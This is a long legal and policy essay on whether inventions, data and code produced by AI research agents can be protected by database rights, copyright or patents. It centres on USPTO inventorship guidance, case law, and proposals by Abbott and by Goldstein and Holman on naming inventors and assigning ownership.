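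The European Court of Justice narrowed the EU database right in 2004, which made it less suited to research agents. The British Horseracing Board maintained a large database of races and runners, and the bookmaker William Hill used some of the information on its website. The judges held that investment in "obtaining" data means spending on finding and collecting materials that already exist. Spending on creating data doesn't count, nor does spending on checking them during creation. The Board had drawn up the lists of runners itself, so it lost.

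Suppose the drug company's agent builds a database from three sources: published results about the protein, scores it predicts for 10,000 molecules, and laboratory measurements of 200 molecules. The agent collects the published results and plainly creates the predicted scores, but the laboratory measurements are harder to classify.

An English case from 2013 helps the firm. Football Dataco, a company that recorded goals and other events during matches, persuaded the Court of Appeal that it was collecting data rather than creating them. Sir Robin Jacob compared this to taking a scientific measurement and thought a scientist would be astonished to hear she was creating the data. On that reasoning, how tightly a molecule binds is a fact that the agent records. A rival could reply that the agent designed and made the molecules, so there was nothing to measure until it acted. The court was not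 deciding a dispute about scientific measurements, and the EU's highest court has not settled how the rule applies to laboratory results.

Under the EU's 2023 Data Act, the database right does not cover data from connected products, meaning devices that collect data and can transmit them. Networked laboratory instruments may well count as connected products.

The firm can rely on the database right most safely for its cheapest work, such as collecting other people's results and organising its own. The experiments cost far more and may earn it no right. Even a valid right would not stop a rival from using one measurement, such as the result for the winning molecule, because a single measurement is not a substantial part of the database.

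### What a firm does with code that nobody owns

In the US, anyone who lawfully gets a copy of code that no person wrote may reuse it. A firm's simplest response is to keep the code on its own servers, where it can be a trade secret, and sell access to what the code does. This works for a laboratory control program but not for software that customers install or web pages whose code is sent to every visitor.

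A firm can also have its programmers rewrite parts of the code. The copyright would cover only what they added or changed, and the firm pays for edits that may not improve the program. But a copier usually can't tell which lines a person wrote, and must guess or rewrite everything. This uncertainty probably deters copying more than the narrow copyright does. It also gives the firm a reason to keep private records of who wrote what, and Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* advises clients to document their contributions.

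Contracts can restrict copying where copyright does not. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced a software licence against a customer who resold telephone listings that had no copyright protection. The European Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that a website owner could limit the use of an unprotected database by contract. But in 2022 another American appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, so a firm cannot enforce it against a stranger who finds a leaked copy.

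Some open-source licences, such as the GNU General Public License, let anyone use and change a program on condition that those who distribute a changed version share its code on the same terms. In the US, copyright makes this condition enforceable against people who never signed anything. If nobody owns the copyright in code that an agent wrote, a company can improve the code and sell the result without sharing its changes. A laboratory that wanted other people's improvements in return for its agent's code may therefore keep the code private, but one that only wanted to give the code away loses almost nothing. The overall effect on openness is unclear.

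Copyright in code matters less if agents make programs easy to rewrite. Copyright never stopped a competitor from writing a different program that does the same job, but the work required did. A rival whose agent can reproduce a program from its documentation in a day gains little by copying it. A firm that sells scientific software would then lose much of copyright's practical value, even if a person had written every line.

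### Yang and Zhang's model

*Generative AI and Copyright* (2024), by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, is an early formal treatment of whether AI output should have copyright. In its model, people choose whether to create content, and an AI company chooses how far to develop a system that learns from existing content. Yang and Zhang vary whether the company may train on people's work without paying and how strongly copyright protects what the AI produces.

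Stronger copyright protection for AI output can slow AI development and make society worse off, even though protecting a product usually encourages people to make the tools for it. For example, people may switch from original work to cheaper AI content, which leaves developers with less new material for training. Letting developers train on copyrighted work without paying benefits everyone when training data are plentiful, but it can hurt creators and consumers when data are scarce. In that case, it may be the better policy only if protection for AI output is weak.

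The model describes the creative industries, and its warning applies only partly to research agents. An agent that runs experiments produces new measurements, so using it need not deprive later systems of new data, as recycled text might. The warning fits code better because developers train coding agents on programs that people have published. If strong copyright in agent-written code led people to write fewer programs themselves, later agents would have less to learn from.

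## The case for keeping the human-inventor rule

Defenders of the human-inventor rule can accept that machines can find useful molecules. They argue that only people and companies respond to the promise of a patent, and that existing law already rewards them whenever a person conceived the invention, however much AI they used. This argument depends heavily on how much a person must contribute, which the United States has worked out in the most detail.

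### Incentives and accountability

The US Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors and Inventors" to promote progress, and American judges describe a patent as an inducement to produce new knowledge, not a natural right. An AI system doesn't work harder because it expects a patent. *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), makes this point by quoting a federal judge in Thaler's copyright case, who wrote that "non-human actors need no incentivization". The office also wanted to avoid hindering later inventors by "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". On this view, refusing a patent in version A of the molecule story is a benefit of the rule, because the molecule stays free for everyone to use.

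The firm behind the agent needs an incentive because bringing a drug to market is expensive. In *When inventors get an AI assist, who gets the patent?*, Elluru and Iancu, the USPTO director from 2018 to 2021, compare AI to the microscope and the computer. They point out that people design, train and direct the system and check that its output works, and conclude that the law should treat those people as inventors.

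Their argument supports the human-inventor rule only if the law is generous about what counts as a human contribution, and they complained that American law was unclear about what counts. They left open whether it is enough for a person to recognise that an AI system's output will work. Research agents have also weakened their premise, since the agent in version A tested 200 molecules by itself.

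Defenders also value having a person who answers for the claim. An American inventor states in an oath or declaration that she believes she is the original inventor. Everyone substantively involved in the application owes the USPTO a duty of candour, and a careless filing can lead to sanctions or loss of the patent. The oath protects the public only if someone eventually checks it, for example when a rival challenges the patent and its lawyers ask the inventor when she thought of the invention and what she knew at the time. An agent's logs may be more complete than her memory, but the firm controls the logs, and only a person can be held to an oath.

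### The American test, step by step

On 28 November 2025 the Federal Register published the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which sets out one test for every invention, whether or not anyone used AI:

1. Only a natural person can be an inventor, as the judges held in *Thaler v. Vidal*. Examiners must reject any application that lists an AI system.
2. Conception is "the touchstone of inventorship". The person's definite and permanent idea must be a particular solution to the problem, not a general goal or a research plan.
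3. The person must have known every element of the claimed invention, clearly enough that only ordinary skill remained to make it work, without extensive research. She must be able to describe it precisely, because otherwise she can't prove later what she had in mind.
4. AI systems are instruments, like laboratory equipment, software or research databases. They may provide services and generate ideas, but they remain the tools of the person who conceived the invention.
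5. The office generally presumes that the people named on the form are the true inventors.

Much of this comes from the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a dispute about the AIDS drug AZT. In late 1984 scientists at Burroughs Wellcome picked AZT, a known compound, and found it worked against two mouse viruses. By 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application for its use against HIV. It had also sent a coded sample to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where scientists soon found it active against live HIV in human cells.

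Two makers of generic drugs argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors, because nobody at the company could reasonably have expected AZT to work before the NIH tests. The judges rejected that argument for five of the six patents. An inventor must have the idea but need not know that it will work, and the company's draft already described the compound, the doses and how to treat a patient. The NIH scientists had used great skill, but they had only confirmed the company's idea.

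The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The judges could not tell from the record whether the company's scientists had thought of this use before an NIH patient study revealed it, so they sent the question back to the trial court. A chemist who conceived a molecule as a cancer drug might therefore not be the inventor of a second use that her AI agent discovered.

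The test also affects firms that file abroad first. An American application can claim the filing date of an earlier foreign one only if the two have at least one human inventor in common, so the USPTO will reject the claim if the foreign application names only a machine. A firm whose German application named its chemist as the person who caused the agent to invent could meet this requirement, but she would still have to pass the American conception test.

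### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The USPTO's February 2024 guidance, which the 2025 notice rescinded in full, took its inventorship test from disputes between human colleagues. In *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), the Federal Circuit set three conditions for joint inventors, now called the Pannu factors. Each person must contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

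In 2024 the USPTO applied these conditions to a single person working with AI. In effect, an examiner compared the person's contribution with the AI's as if the two were co-inventors, even though the AI could not be named as one.

| Question about one person working with AI | February 2024 (rescinded) | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What must she have done? | Contributed significantly to every claim | Conceived the invention |
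| Is it enough to give the system a problem? | No, though the way she constructed the prompt could count | A general goal is not enough; prompts not discussed |
| Is it enough to recognise a good output? | Not necessarily | Not discussed |
| Can building or training the system count? | Yes, if done for the specific problem | Not discussed |
| Is it enough to own or oversee the system? | No | Not discussed |

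The USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer* illustrates the old approach with a case much like the molecule story. A professor and her postdoctoral fellow use an existing AI model to score about 20,000 known compounds against a cancer protein. They make the best six, pick one and change its structure so that it binds more selectively. The USPTO treated both of them as inventors of the changed compound, but not the colleague who ran the model or the data scientist who had trained it for general use.

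In a second scenario, the same colleague builds a new model for this problem, and the professor defines the properties that it must optimise. The model outputs a new molecule, and nobody alters it. The USPTO counted both people as inventors because the model was an essential building block of the molecule. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2025 test, because neither of them had the structure in mind until the model produced it. The USPTO withdrew the examples along with the guidance, according to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*.

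Patent lawyers had criticised the 2024 approach from the start. Osha's *USPTO Issues New Guidance On AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* (2025) points out that the Pannu factors assume at least one other human contributor, but there is none when one person works with AI. Filewrapper's *USPTO’s 2025 Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* describes fears that examiners would reject too many applications and that applicants would play down the AI's role. Politics also mattered. The 2024 guidance carried out an executive order by President Biden. The USPTO's announcement of the new notice, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), presents the change as implementing a January 2025 order on American leadership in AI.

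Lawyers tend to say the change relaxed the standard. Cooley's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) calls the old standard "heightened". Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that someone who interprets ambiguous AI results and decides what to try next may now be able to claim inventorship.

Read literally, however, the new test is stricter for a person working alone. She must now have conceived the whole invention, whereas in 2024 she needed only to have made a significant contribution to it, and the AI system could have supplied the rest. Both readings can be right. Examiners now have less reason to question her, but neither notice binds the courts, and a judge may hold her to the full definition of conception.

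When two or more people work with an agent, the Pannu factors still determine which of them are inventors. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* objects that the USPTO ignores the collaborative nature of drug discovery and the differences between AI models. If the chemist works with an engineer who set up the agent, the notice explains how to compare their contributions, but not what happens if neither supplied the molecule's structure.

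### When the idea is complete only after the experiment

Conception is easy for a simple object like a dinner fork, which an inventor can picture completely (Seymore 2025). For a chemical compound, American courts require the inventor to know both its structure and a workable way to make it, but chemists often don't know the structure of what they are looking for until they have found it.

Courts accept that some inventors complete the idea only when an experiment succeeds, a doctrine called simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. In *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), two parties each claimed to be the first to use certain known compounds as insecticides. The court found that before the tests neither had known which insects the compounds would kill or how to apply them. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), which concerned the gene for a human protein, the court found no conception until scientists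 had cloned the gene, partly because others had tried the strategy suggested for cloning it and failed.

The trade magazine GEN (2009) finds this doctrine inconsistent with the rule that an inventor need not know that her invention will work. The judges in the AZT case reasoned that a scientist with a particular molecule in mind has completed conception even if she doubts that it will work, but has conceived nothing if she doesn't yet know which molecule it is. In their view, the general unpredictability of biology doesn't change this.

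An agent's search produces this second kind of uncertainty. Nobody at the drug company knew the structure of the winning molecule until the agent had run its tests, so the chemist could not have conceived it before she saw the result. The doctrine allows conception to come that late, but it addresses only when conception occurred. She must still show that she was the one who conceived the molecule.

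Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, someone who carries out a successful experiment with an AI system's output could be an inventor, but someone who merely recognises the output's value is not necessarily one, particularly when that value would be apparent to any skilled person. The USPTO cited *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), a case about a cancer treatment in which the judges accepted one of the scientists as a joint inventor. He had found 292 genetic sequences with an automated database search and then run experiments showing which tumours produced a certain protein.

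The USPTO has withdrawn that guidance, but the court decisions behind it still stand. Under those decisions, a chemist who tests the output herself or has to work out what a puzzling result means has a much stronger claim to inventorship than one who only reads a finished report.

### Applying the test to versions A, B and C

The chemist in version B is probably an inventor under both sets of guidance, because she altered the agent's molecule, as the two scientists did in the USPTO's first scenario. But inventorship depends on what each patent claim covers, so a claim to the molecule as the agent first proposed it might have no human inventor. The manufacturing route could also cause trouble. In *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012), the court treated a chemist who had supplied a method of making certain compounds as a co-inventor of the compounds. If making the altered molecule takes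 more than ordinary skill and the agent worked out how to do it, a rival could argue that the chemist's conception was incomplete.

Version C is uncertain because it depends on how much the chemist's instructions left open. Suppose the scaffold had one free position and she listed four chemical groups to try there. She would have had every candidate in mind, and the agent would only have tested which worked best, much as the NIH scientists tested AZT. But in the story the agent proposed 10,000 molecules, which makes her instructions look more like a research plan.

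The Federal Circuit's *Board of Education v. American Bioscience, Inc.* (2003) gives some support to the chemist in version C, who chose structural features as two of the inventors in that case did. Those two men, who worked at a drug company, had the idea of combining two structural features in a family of cancer compounds, and they hired a chemist, Chunlin Tao, who made the compounds. A university asked the court to remove the two men from the patent. The judges refused because there was no evidence that the idea of the combination had come from anyone else.

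But Tao was named on that patent too, so together the inventors could account for each whole compound. In version C an agent did Tao's part, and no person supplied the rest of the idea. The 2024 guidance would probably have accepted the chemist's share as a significant contribution. Under the 2025 notice she has to show that she conceived the complete molecule, so she may be worse off. She could instead claim the whole group of molecules her instructions describe, but the application would then have to explain how to make and use molecules across the group.

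In version A the chemist only set a general goal, so she probably isn't an inventor. Her best argument relies on the USPTO's description of AI as laboratory equipment. If the agent is only an instrument, she became the first person to know the molecule's structure when she read the agent's report, like a chemist who reads a structure off a machine. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the USPTO's appeal board found that a researcher who had identified the active structure among several compounds was the inventor, because nobody had conceived it before.

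The weakness in this argument is that the agent had already identified the molecule when it reported to her. American judges have also been reluctant to reward recognition alone. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), they held that obtaining an invention from someone else and appreciating its value was not conception. Plant patent law similarly requires a breeder to have helped create a new plant, not just noticed that it was unique. A court could distinguish both, because *Solvay* involved another human inventor and the plant rule comes from a different part of the statute. The chemist would have a stronger case if the agent had given her 200 ambiguous results and she had worked out which molecule was promising.

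If the firm simply named her and the USPTO granted the patent, a challenger would need clear and convincing evidence that she was not the inventor.

### The objection that "tool" hides the real question

Critics say that the USPTO has merged the question of who conceived an invention with the question of who may be named as its inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the court answered only the second. Osha notes that the judges did not decide whether an AI system can make a contribution that would count as inventorship if a person had made it. In its 2025 notice, the USPTO reasons that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person, so no question of joint inventorship arises. But a system that can't be named as an inventor may still have contributed to the invention. The USPTO accepted in 2024 that AI systems may do things that could amount to inventorship if a human did them.

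*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), by lawyers at the American firm Sterne Kessler, objects that if the agent supplied a significant part of the idea, the human's conception may be incomplete and the patent may name the wrong inventors. A patent owner can normally correct such a mistake by adding the missing person, but can't add an agent, so the patent could be invalid. The lawyers would let owners file without naming any inventor.

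The USPTO's reply draws on older cases about human helpers. In *Shatterproof Glass* (1985), the court accepted that an inventor may "use the services, ideas, and aid of others" without losing the right to a patent. In 1853 the Supreme Court held that asking experts for information and acting on it did not weaken Samuel Morse's rights in the telegraph. By the same reasoning, the chemist should not lose her patent because she took advice from a machine.

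This reply works well for version B, where the chemist used the agent's suggestion to reach an idea of her own, but it's much weaker for version A. Morse gathered information and then conceived the invention himself. When a human helper supplies a significant part of the new idea, American law generally makes that helper a co-inventor under the Pannu factors. The cases about help therefore don't show that an inventor may take the whole solution from someone else.

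But defenders of the rule don't need them to. Even if the agent is called a tool, the 2025 notice still requires the chemist to have conceived the invention, so version A fails, as defenders think it should. The objection is strongest in version C, where the law ignores the agent's contribution when deciding who the inventors are but may still count the gap the agent filled against the chemist.

No court has yet settled how to treat that gap. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that anyone valuing an AI-assisted invention should discount it for doubt about who contributed what. Osha advises inventors to record how they trained the system, what prompts they used and how they analysed or changed the results. American courts already want evidence of conception beyond the inventor's own word, so such records would help the chemist in version B. In version A, they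 would show that she had only set the goal.

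## The case for patents on inventions no human conceived

In version A the American patent would probably fail, and any company could then make the molecule. Defenders of the human-inventor rule see that as a gain for the public. The case for patenting AI-generated inventions starts from the problem that patients gain nothing until somebody pays for clinical trials, and a company has less reason to pay if rivals can copy the drug.

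### Abbott's argument

The best-known advocate of such patents is Ryan Abbott, a physician and law professor at the University of Surrey who helped to file Thaler's DABUS applications. In *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), Abbott argues that although computers don't care about patents, the people who build, own and run them do, and a computer is worth more to those people if they can patent its discoveries. In his later book, *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), he writes that such patents "would make inventive AI more valuable and incentivize AI development" (quoted in Michael Rosen, *AI Invents—But Should It Get Patents, Too?*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). A patent on the agent itself would not have the same effect, because it would stop rivals from copying the agent but not from selling the molecules it finds.

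Abbott also thinks the current rule wastes effort. In comments to the USPTO, Abbott (2019) warned that a company with an efficient inventing machine might use human researchers instead, just to get a patent. Patent lawyers now recommend something similar. Sterne Kessler's *When AI drives discovery* (2026) suggests modifying an AI-generated molecule so that the patent claims something people developed, and adds that the change need not be the breakthrough. A firm that follows this advice may have to repeat some tests on the new version, even if the original worked just as well.

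Patents would also encourage owners to disclose what their machines find and turn it into products. Abbott cites an estimate that work before human testing makes up about 31% of the cost of an approved drug. If agents made all of that work free, roughly $1.8 billion of the $2.6 billion total would remain. The estimate is contested and includes the cost of failed drugs, which better molecules might reduce. But the large remaining cost is why cheap invention doesn't remove the case for a drug patent.

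His remaining argument concerns honesty. Taking credit for a machine's work makes the achievements of people who invented without one look smaller, though it does not harm the machine. People were doing this long before DABUS. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Thaler named himself in the 1990s, on his lawyer's advice, as the inventor of something his Creativity Machine had produced. In 2005 the computer scientist John Koza received a patent on a controller that his "Invention Machine" had designed, and the examiner did not know a computer had designed it.

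Abbott admitted in 2016 that he had no quantitative evidence that patents on inventions no human conceived would do more good than harm. Patents raise prices and can block later research, and he thought they might be unnecessary in software and in universities. He also expected some people to build inventing machines out of curiosity or for their reputations. Still, he judged that the extra financial incentive would probably help. AI companies have since invested heavily without any settled right to patent what their systems invent, so his argument now looks stronger for funding drug trials than for funding agents.

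### Naming the machine

Abbott would name the AI as the inventor and give the patent to the AI's owner. If a person also contributed, the patent would name both. He argued that the USPTO could do this without new legislation. In his reading, Congress described inventors as "individuals" to ensure that employees got credit when companies owned the patents, and it wasn't thinking about machines in 1952. The Federal Circuit rejected that reading in *Thaler v. Vidal*, so Congress would now have to act.

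This proposal tells a patent's readers most accurately where the idea came from. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* reports that Thaler refused to name himself as inventor in his American applications because he thought doing so would be a materially false statement to the government. He later offered his own name in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, so applicants may abandon that principle when they must name a human to get a patent.

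But it may be hard to say which machine to name. Insilico Medicine found its drug rentosertib with one system that searched for disease targets and another that ran 30 generative models in parallel to design molecules. A list of these programs would tell the public little, and none of them could sign legal documents. Abbott has a simpler proposal, which is to require applicants to disclose whenever an AI contributed to the conception of an invention. This would provide most of the same information, and Congress could adopt it without calling any machine an inventor.

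### Counting the people who steer

Lawmakers could instead widen conception to cover people who set an agent's constraints and direct its search. The German and Swiss decisions already lean toward this approach, as did parts of the USPTO's withdrawn 2024 guidance. The chemist in version C would then be an inventor, because she specified the scaffold and the binding constraints. A person would still sign the oath, and the company would still get its rights from her.

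Insilico's drug rentosertib is a possible example. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III* describes how the company's scientists chose the site on the target protein where the drug should bind, then added a chemical requirement to narrow the results. Insilico's general counsel, Joanna Wang, has written that picking the best candidates also took significant human expertise. The company's two US patents on the drug name only people as inventors. A wider test would make those patents safer because, as Steptoe points out, no court or agency has said how much of a molecule's conception the present test requires to happen in a person's mind.

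Widening the definition of conception does little for version A unless the term becomes almost meaningless. Abbott objects to counting a programmer as an inventor if they never imagined the particular result, since nobody treats an inventor's teachers or parents as co-inventors. He is also wary of rewarding whoever first recognises a good output. If someone asks an AI for a better phone battery and it returns a finished design, the first person to read the report might be an intern or a visitor. As a fallback, Abbott suggested that the law could deem the AI's owner, user or programmer to be the inventor. That would settle who gets the patent, but it would give up on honest attribution, one of his main reasons for wanting reform.

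### Filing by the owner

Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, the Sterne Kessler lawyers who wrote *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, base their case for filing without a named inventor on four recent discoveries:

- Researchers suspected that TNF, a signalling protein, was involved in a rare condition called idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease. Separately, an AI system rated how likely each approved drug was to treat each disease, and it ranked adalimumab first for this one. A patient whom other treatments had failed went into long-term remission on it.
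- An AI system generated nearly 30 million structures for a new antibiotic. After filtering, researchers made and tested 22 compounds, and one of them, DN1, was potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*. Nobody knew its structure until the system generated it.
- Insilico's systems identified both rentosertib and the protein it acts on.
- A system from the Chinese company Tencent repeatedly proposed and tested versions of an enzyme called chitinase, using each round of results to improve the next. One version stayed active at about 85°C, far above the range of natural versions.

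The Castleman's case is the weakest of the four. Adalimumab works by blocking TNF, so a doctor who suspected TNF could have thought of the drug without searching thousands of others. The chitinase case looks most like version A, because the system revised its own proposals after seeing the results. Goldstein and Holman also overstate the speed of the rentosertib project. They write that the drug entered Phase II trials about 18 months after its target was discovered, but the scientists wrote in their own paper, which Steptoe quotes, that they took that long to choose a candidate for preclinical testing.

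Goldstein and Holman say they don't have enough facts to judge who the inventors were in any of these cases. The cases show that AI systems now supply structures that would make a human colleague who supplied them a serious candidate for co-inventor, but not that any particular patent is invalid.

Lawyers still worry most that an owner can't correct a patent by adding an AI system as an inventor. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026), the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid because its owner could not find a co-inventor it had left off and so could not add him. A drug company might likewise learn, after paying for clinical trials, that its patent had never been valid.

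Goldstein and Holman propose three changes to the Patent Act:

- Congress would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definitions of inventor and joint inventor, and in the rules for disputes over whether one applicant took an invention from another. The new term would cover people and AI systems.
- It would repeal section 115, which requires applications to name the inventor and each inventor to sign an oath or declaration. It would also remove the oath from the section on joint inventors.
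- It would amend section 118 so that any legal or equitable owner could apply, even one who had not received the invention from a human inventor. (An equitable owner is someone whose claim to a thing a court would recognise even though another person holds the formal title.)

The owner would still have to describe the invention fully, and nobody could attack the patent for leaving out a contributor. Goldstein and Holman think Congress has the power to allow such patents, since the appeal courts in both of Thaler's American cases relied on the wording of statutes, not on the Constitution. They acknowledge that James Madison's defence of patents and copyrights as "the claims of individuals" in *The Federalist* No. 43 is awkward for this view, and a trial judge relied on that essay in Thaler's copyright case.

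They also considered a shorter amendment, which would bar challenges to a patent on the ground that an AI system had conceived all or part of the invention. Congress has already made a similar change to the duty to describe the best way of carrying out an invention, and failing to do so no longer makes a patent invalid. They rejected the amendment because applicants would still have to name a person as the inventor. Someone with no claim to be an inventor could exaggerate her part, or lie about it, and nobody could use that against the patent.

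This is a good reason to prefer owner filing, because an applicant who need not name an inventor has no reason to name a false one. But the public couldn't tell from a patent with no named inventor whether a person or a machine had the idea, unless Congress also adopted Abbott's duty to disclose the AI's role. Repealing section 115 would also remove the requirement to name scientists who conceived their inventions. The Paris Convention, the main international treaty on patents, gives inventors a right to be named in the patent, so Congress would probably need to keep some way for them to insist on it.

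The change would help less outside the United States. A drug company usually wants patents in Europe and Japan too, and Japanese courts refuse to protect an invention that no person made. A US patent protects sales in the US market wherever the research took place, so a company can't replace it with a German one. This weakens Goldstein and Holman's warning that, without the change, innovators may seek protection in more flexible countries.

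### Who would own the patent

Goldstein and Holman would let "the owner" apply for a patent, but they don't say who owns an invention that no person made. An inventor's employment contract normally settles ownership. Without an inventor, at least four parties could claim the invention, and which of them gets it affects who would invest.

| Default owner | In the molecule story | Who gains a reason to invest | Main drawback |
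|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI company that built the agent | AI companies, in agents that discover more | The drug company must secure rights to the molecule before risking money on trials |
| Operator | The drug company that runs the agent | Companies that pay for experiments and trials | The AI company earns only what it charges for access |
| User | The chemist who sets the task | People who think of good tasks, unless their employer takes the rights by contract | A single request could earn a patent |
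| Owner of the data or laboratory | A hospital with patient records, or an outside laboratory | Holders of scarce data and equipment, who might share more | Several parties may claim one molecule |

Abbott would give patents on an AI's inventions to the AI's owner by default, leaving everyone free to agree otherwise by contract. His example was Watson, an IBM system that outside developers could use without owning it. He thought IBM might restrict access if users owned what Watson invented, but would promote access if IBM owned the inventions. He opposed giving the patents to developers who had sold their machines, because they would have trouble tracking what the machines later invented. But he noted that a developer could remain the owner by licensing its system instead of selling it.

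Most companies now use the leading AI models as an online service, and the developer keeps ownership of the model. Abbott's rule would therefore make the developer the first owner of the drug company's molecule. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to open-weight models, since anyone can download and run their own copy. Abbott suggested that where software has no owner, the patent could go to the user or the invention could enter the public domain.

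Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the user owns the output as far as the law allows, and OpenAI transfers all its rights in it, "if any". OpenAI's contract for business customers does the same, and Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar clause. These developers give up their rights to the outputs and still sell access widely, which is the opposite of what Abbott expected from IBM. This isn't a clean test of his prediction, however, because a developer gives up very little when the law grants no patent on what its system invents alone.

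If the law adopted Abbott's rule, the words "if any" would matter much more, because the clause would transfer a whole patent. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, so a rival might look for a breach to argue that the drug company never owned its patent. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, and its transfer to one customer doesn't cover theirs. Two drug companies that gave the same agent the same target could both get the same molecule, and the patent would normally go to whichever applied first. OpenAI's *Business terms* also bar customers from using output to build competing models, so a customer that wants an agent for AI research may own the results but be unable to use them as it likes.

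Developers may want a larger share in future. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing" could follow in fields including drug discovery (OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). After some alarm, OpenAI's Kevin Weil said this meant partnerships with large organisations, not a claim on individual users' discoveries (The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*). In February, Sam Altman said OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs in return for a royalty, but it had no such deals at the time (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026)).

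A royalty like that would reward the developer without making it the owner. The operator therefore seems the best default owner, because it usually pays for the experiments and is most likely to pay for the trials, the costs that most need protection. Abbott's hope of rewarding the people who build better agents favours ownership by the developer, but an AI company can negotiate a price with a drug company before the work starts, as can owners of data and laboratories. Tomašev and colleagues expect research to pass through long chains of agents and institutions, each of which will need to be paid. Making all of them co-owners would be a mistake in the United States, where each co-owner can generally use or license a patent without asking the rest, so the drug company could lose its exclusivity to its own laboratory.

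### Patents in bulk

Critics fear that the owners of capable agents could collect thousands of patents at little cost and charge everyone else for using them. American Action Forum's *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law?* notes that a 20-year monopoly becomes harder to justify as AI makes discovery cheaper. Abbott expected these patents to concentrate ownership in large companies. In his example, IBM's computer works out the sequence of every possible antibody and matches one to each patient's cancer, which lets IBM patent the cure.

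He answers that society would then have a cure it might otherwise have lacked, along with a public description of it. Governments could limit abuse by issuing compulsory licences, which let others make a patented product without the owner's consent, or by using march-in rights. March-in rights are a weak safeguard, because in America they apply only to inventions made with federal money.

A better answer is that patent law requires applicants to show what an invention is useful for, so IBM could not patent every antibody merely by listing the sequences. Publishing the list could also stop anyone, including IBM, from later patenting those structures, because they would no longer be new. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), a reply to an article in the journal *Science*, points out that most countries already require enough evidence to support a claim, but that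 it need not come from living animals. Computer predictions can sometimes be enough, and the standard for a new therapy is usually far below what drug regulators require.

An owner could therefore patent many plausible molecules and develop only a few. Tomašev and colleagues expect ideas to become almost free but testing them to stay expensive. That would limit how many molecules anyone can turn into medicines, but not how many an owner can claim and leave unused, so it only partly answers the objection. Abbott would also make patents harder to get by judging obviousness against what a commonly used AI could find.

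### Someone to answer for the claim

Letting the owner file would also remove the inventor's oath, and with it the person a rival's lawyers can question about where the idea came from. Under Goldstein and Holman's proposal, the patent might name only a company.

In version A, though, the chemist has little to tell the lawyers because she set a goal and read a report. An oath from her would be either false or useless. The company controls the agent and its logs, and would be the applicant on record. The duty of candour to the USPTO would still apply, and a court could still order the company to produce its logs and make its staff available for questioning.

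OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) already hold users responsible for the actions of its agents and require them to provide oversight that suits the task. But these are contractual duties to OpenAI, and they give a rival or a patient no right to an explanation.

The better reply is that Congress could replace the inventor's oath with one sworn by a named officer of the company. The officer would attest to how the invention came about, including what the agent did, and face the same penalties for lying as an inventor does now. That would put the duty on someone with the power to find out. Goldstein and Holman would repeal the oath without replacing it, which leaves their proposal more exposed to this objection than it needs to be.

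## The case for weaker protection or none

Goldstein and Holman would let a company patent whatever its agent finds. In *Patents after the Invention Machine* (2026), Gaétan de Rassenfosse of the Swiss university EPFL asks whether the public would get anything in return. He thinks the dispute over machine inventors has distracted people from the main economic change, which is that AI makes candidate inventions very cheap to produce. If an invention would have appeared without a patent, the patent is a windfall for its owner and everyone else loses access. He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where turning an idea into a product remains expensive.

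### A patent for every output

Suppose the drug company spends $10 million on its agent and laboratory, and each search then costs $5,000. A thousand searches bring the total to $15 million. If each search yields something patentable, the last patent adds only $5,000 in search costs but excludes rivals for as long as the first.

An earlier article, *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2024), suggests treating a machine and everything it invents as one "mega invention", which costs a lot to start and very little to extend. Granting a patent for each output makes some sense, because a more productive machine then earns more protection. But at some point the machine's new inventions have very little value, and further patents help the owner only by enlarging its portfolio. Outsiders can't see where that point is, and it differs between machines.

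Large patent portfolios do harm that a single patent does not. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a theoretical result that when one firm's portfolio grows, its rival has less reason to develop a new product. They also expect more patent thickets, in which a company must get permission from many patent owners to sell one product, such as a smartphone. Manufacturers often deal with thickets by licensing their patents to each other. A firm that only buys and enforces patents has no reason to do this, because it sells nothing that could infringe anyone else's patents.

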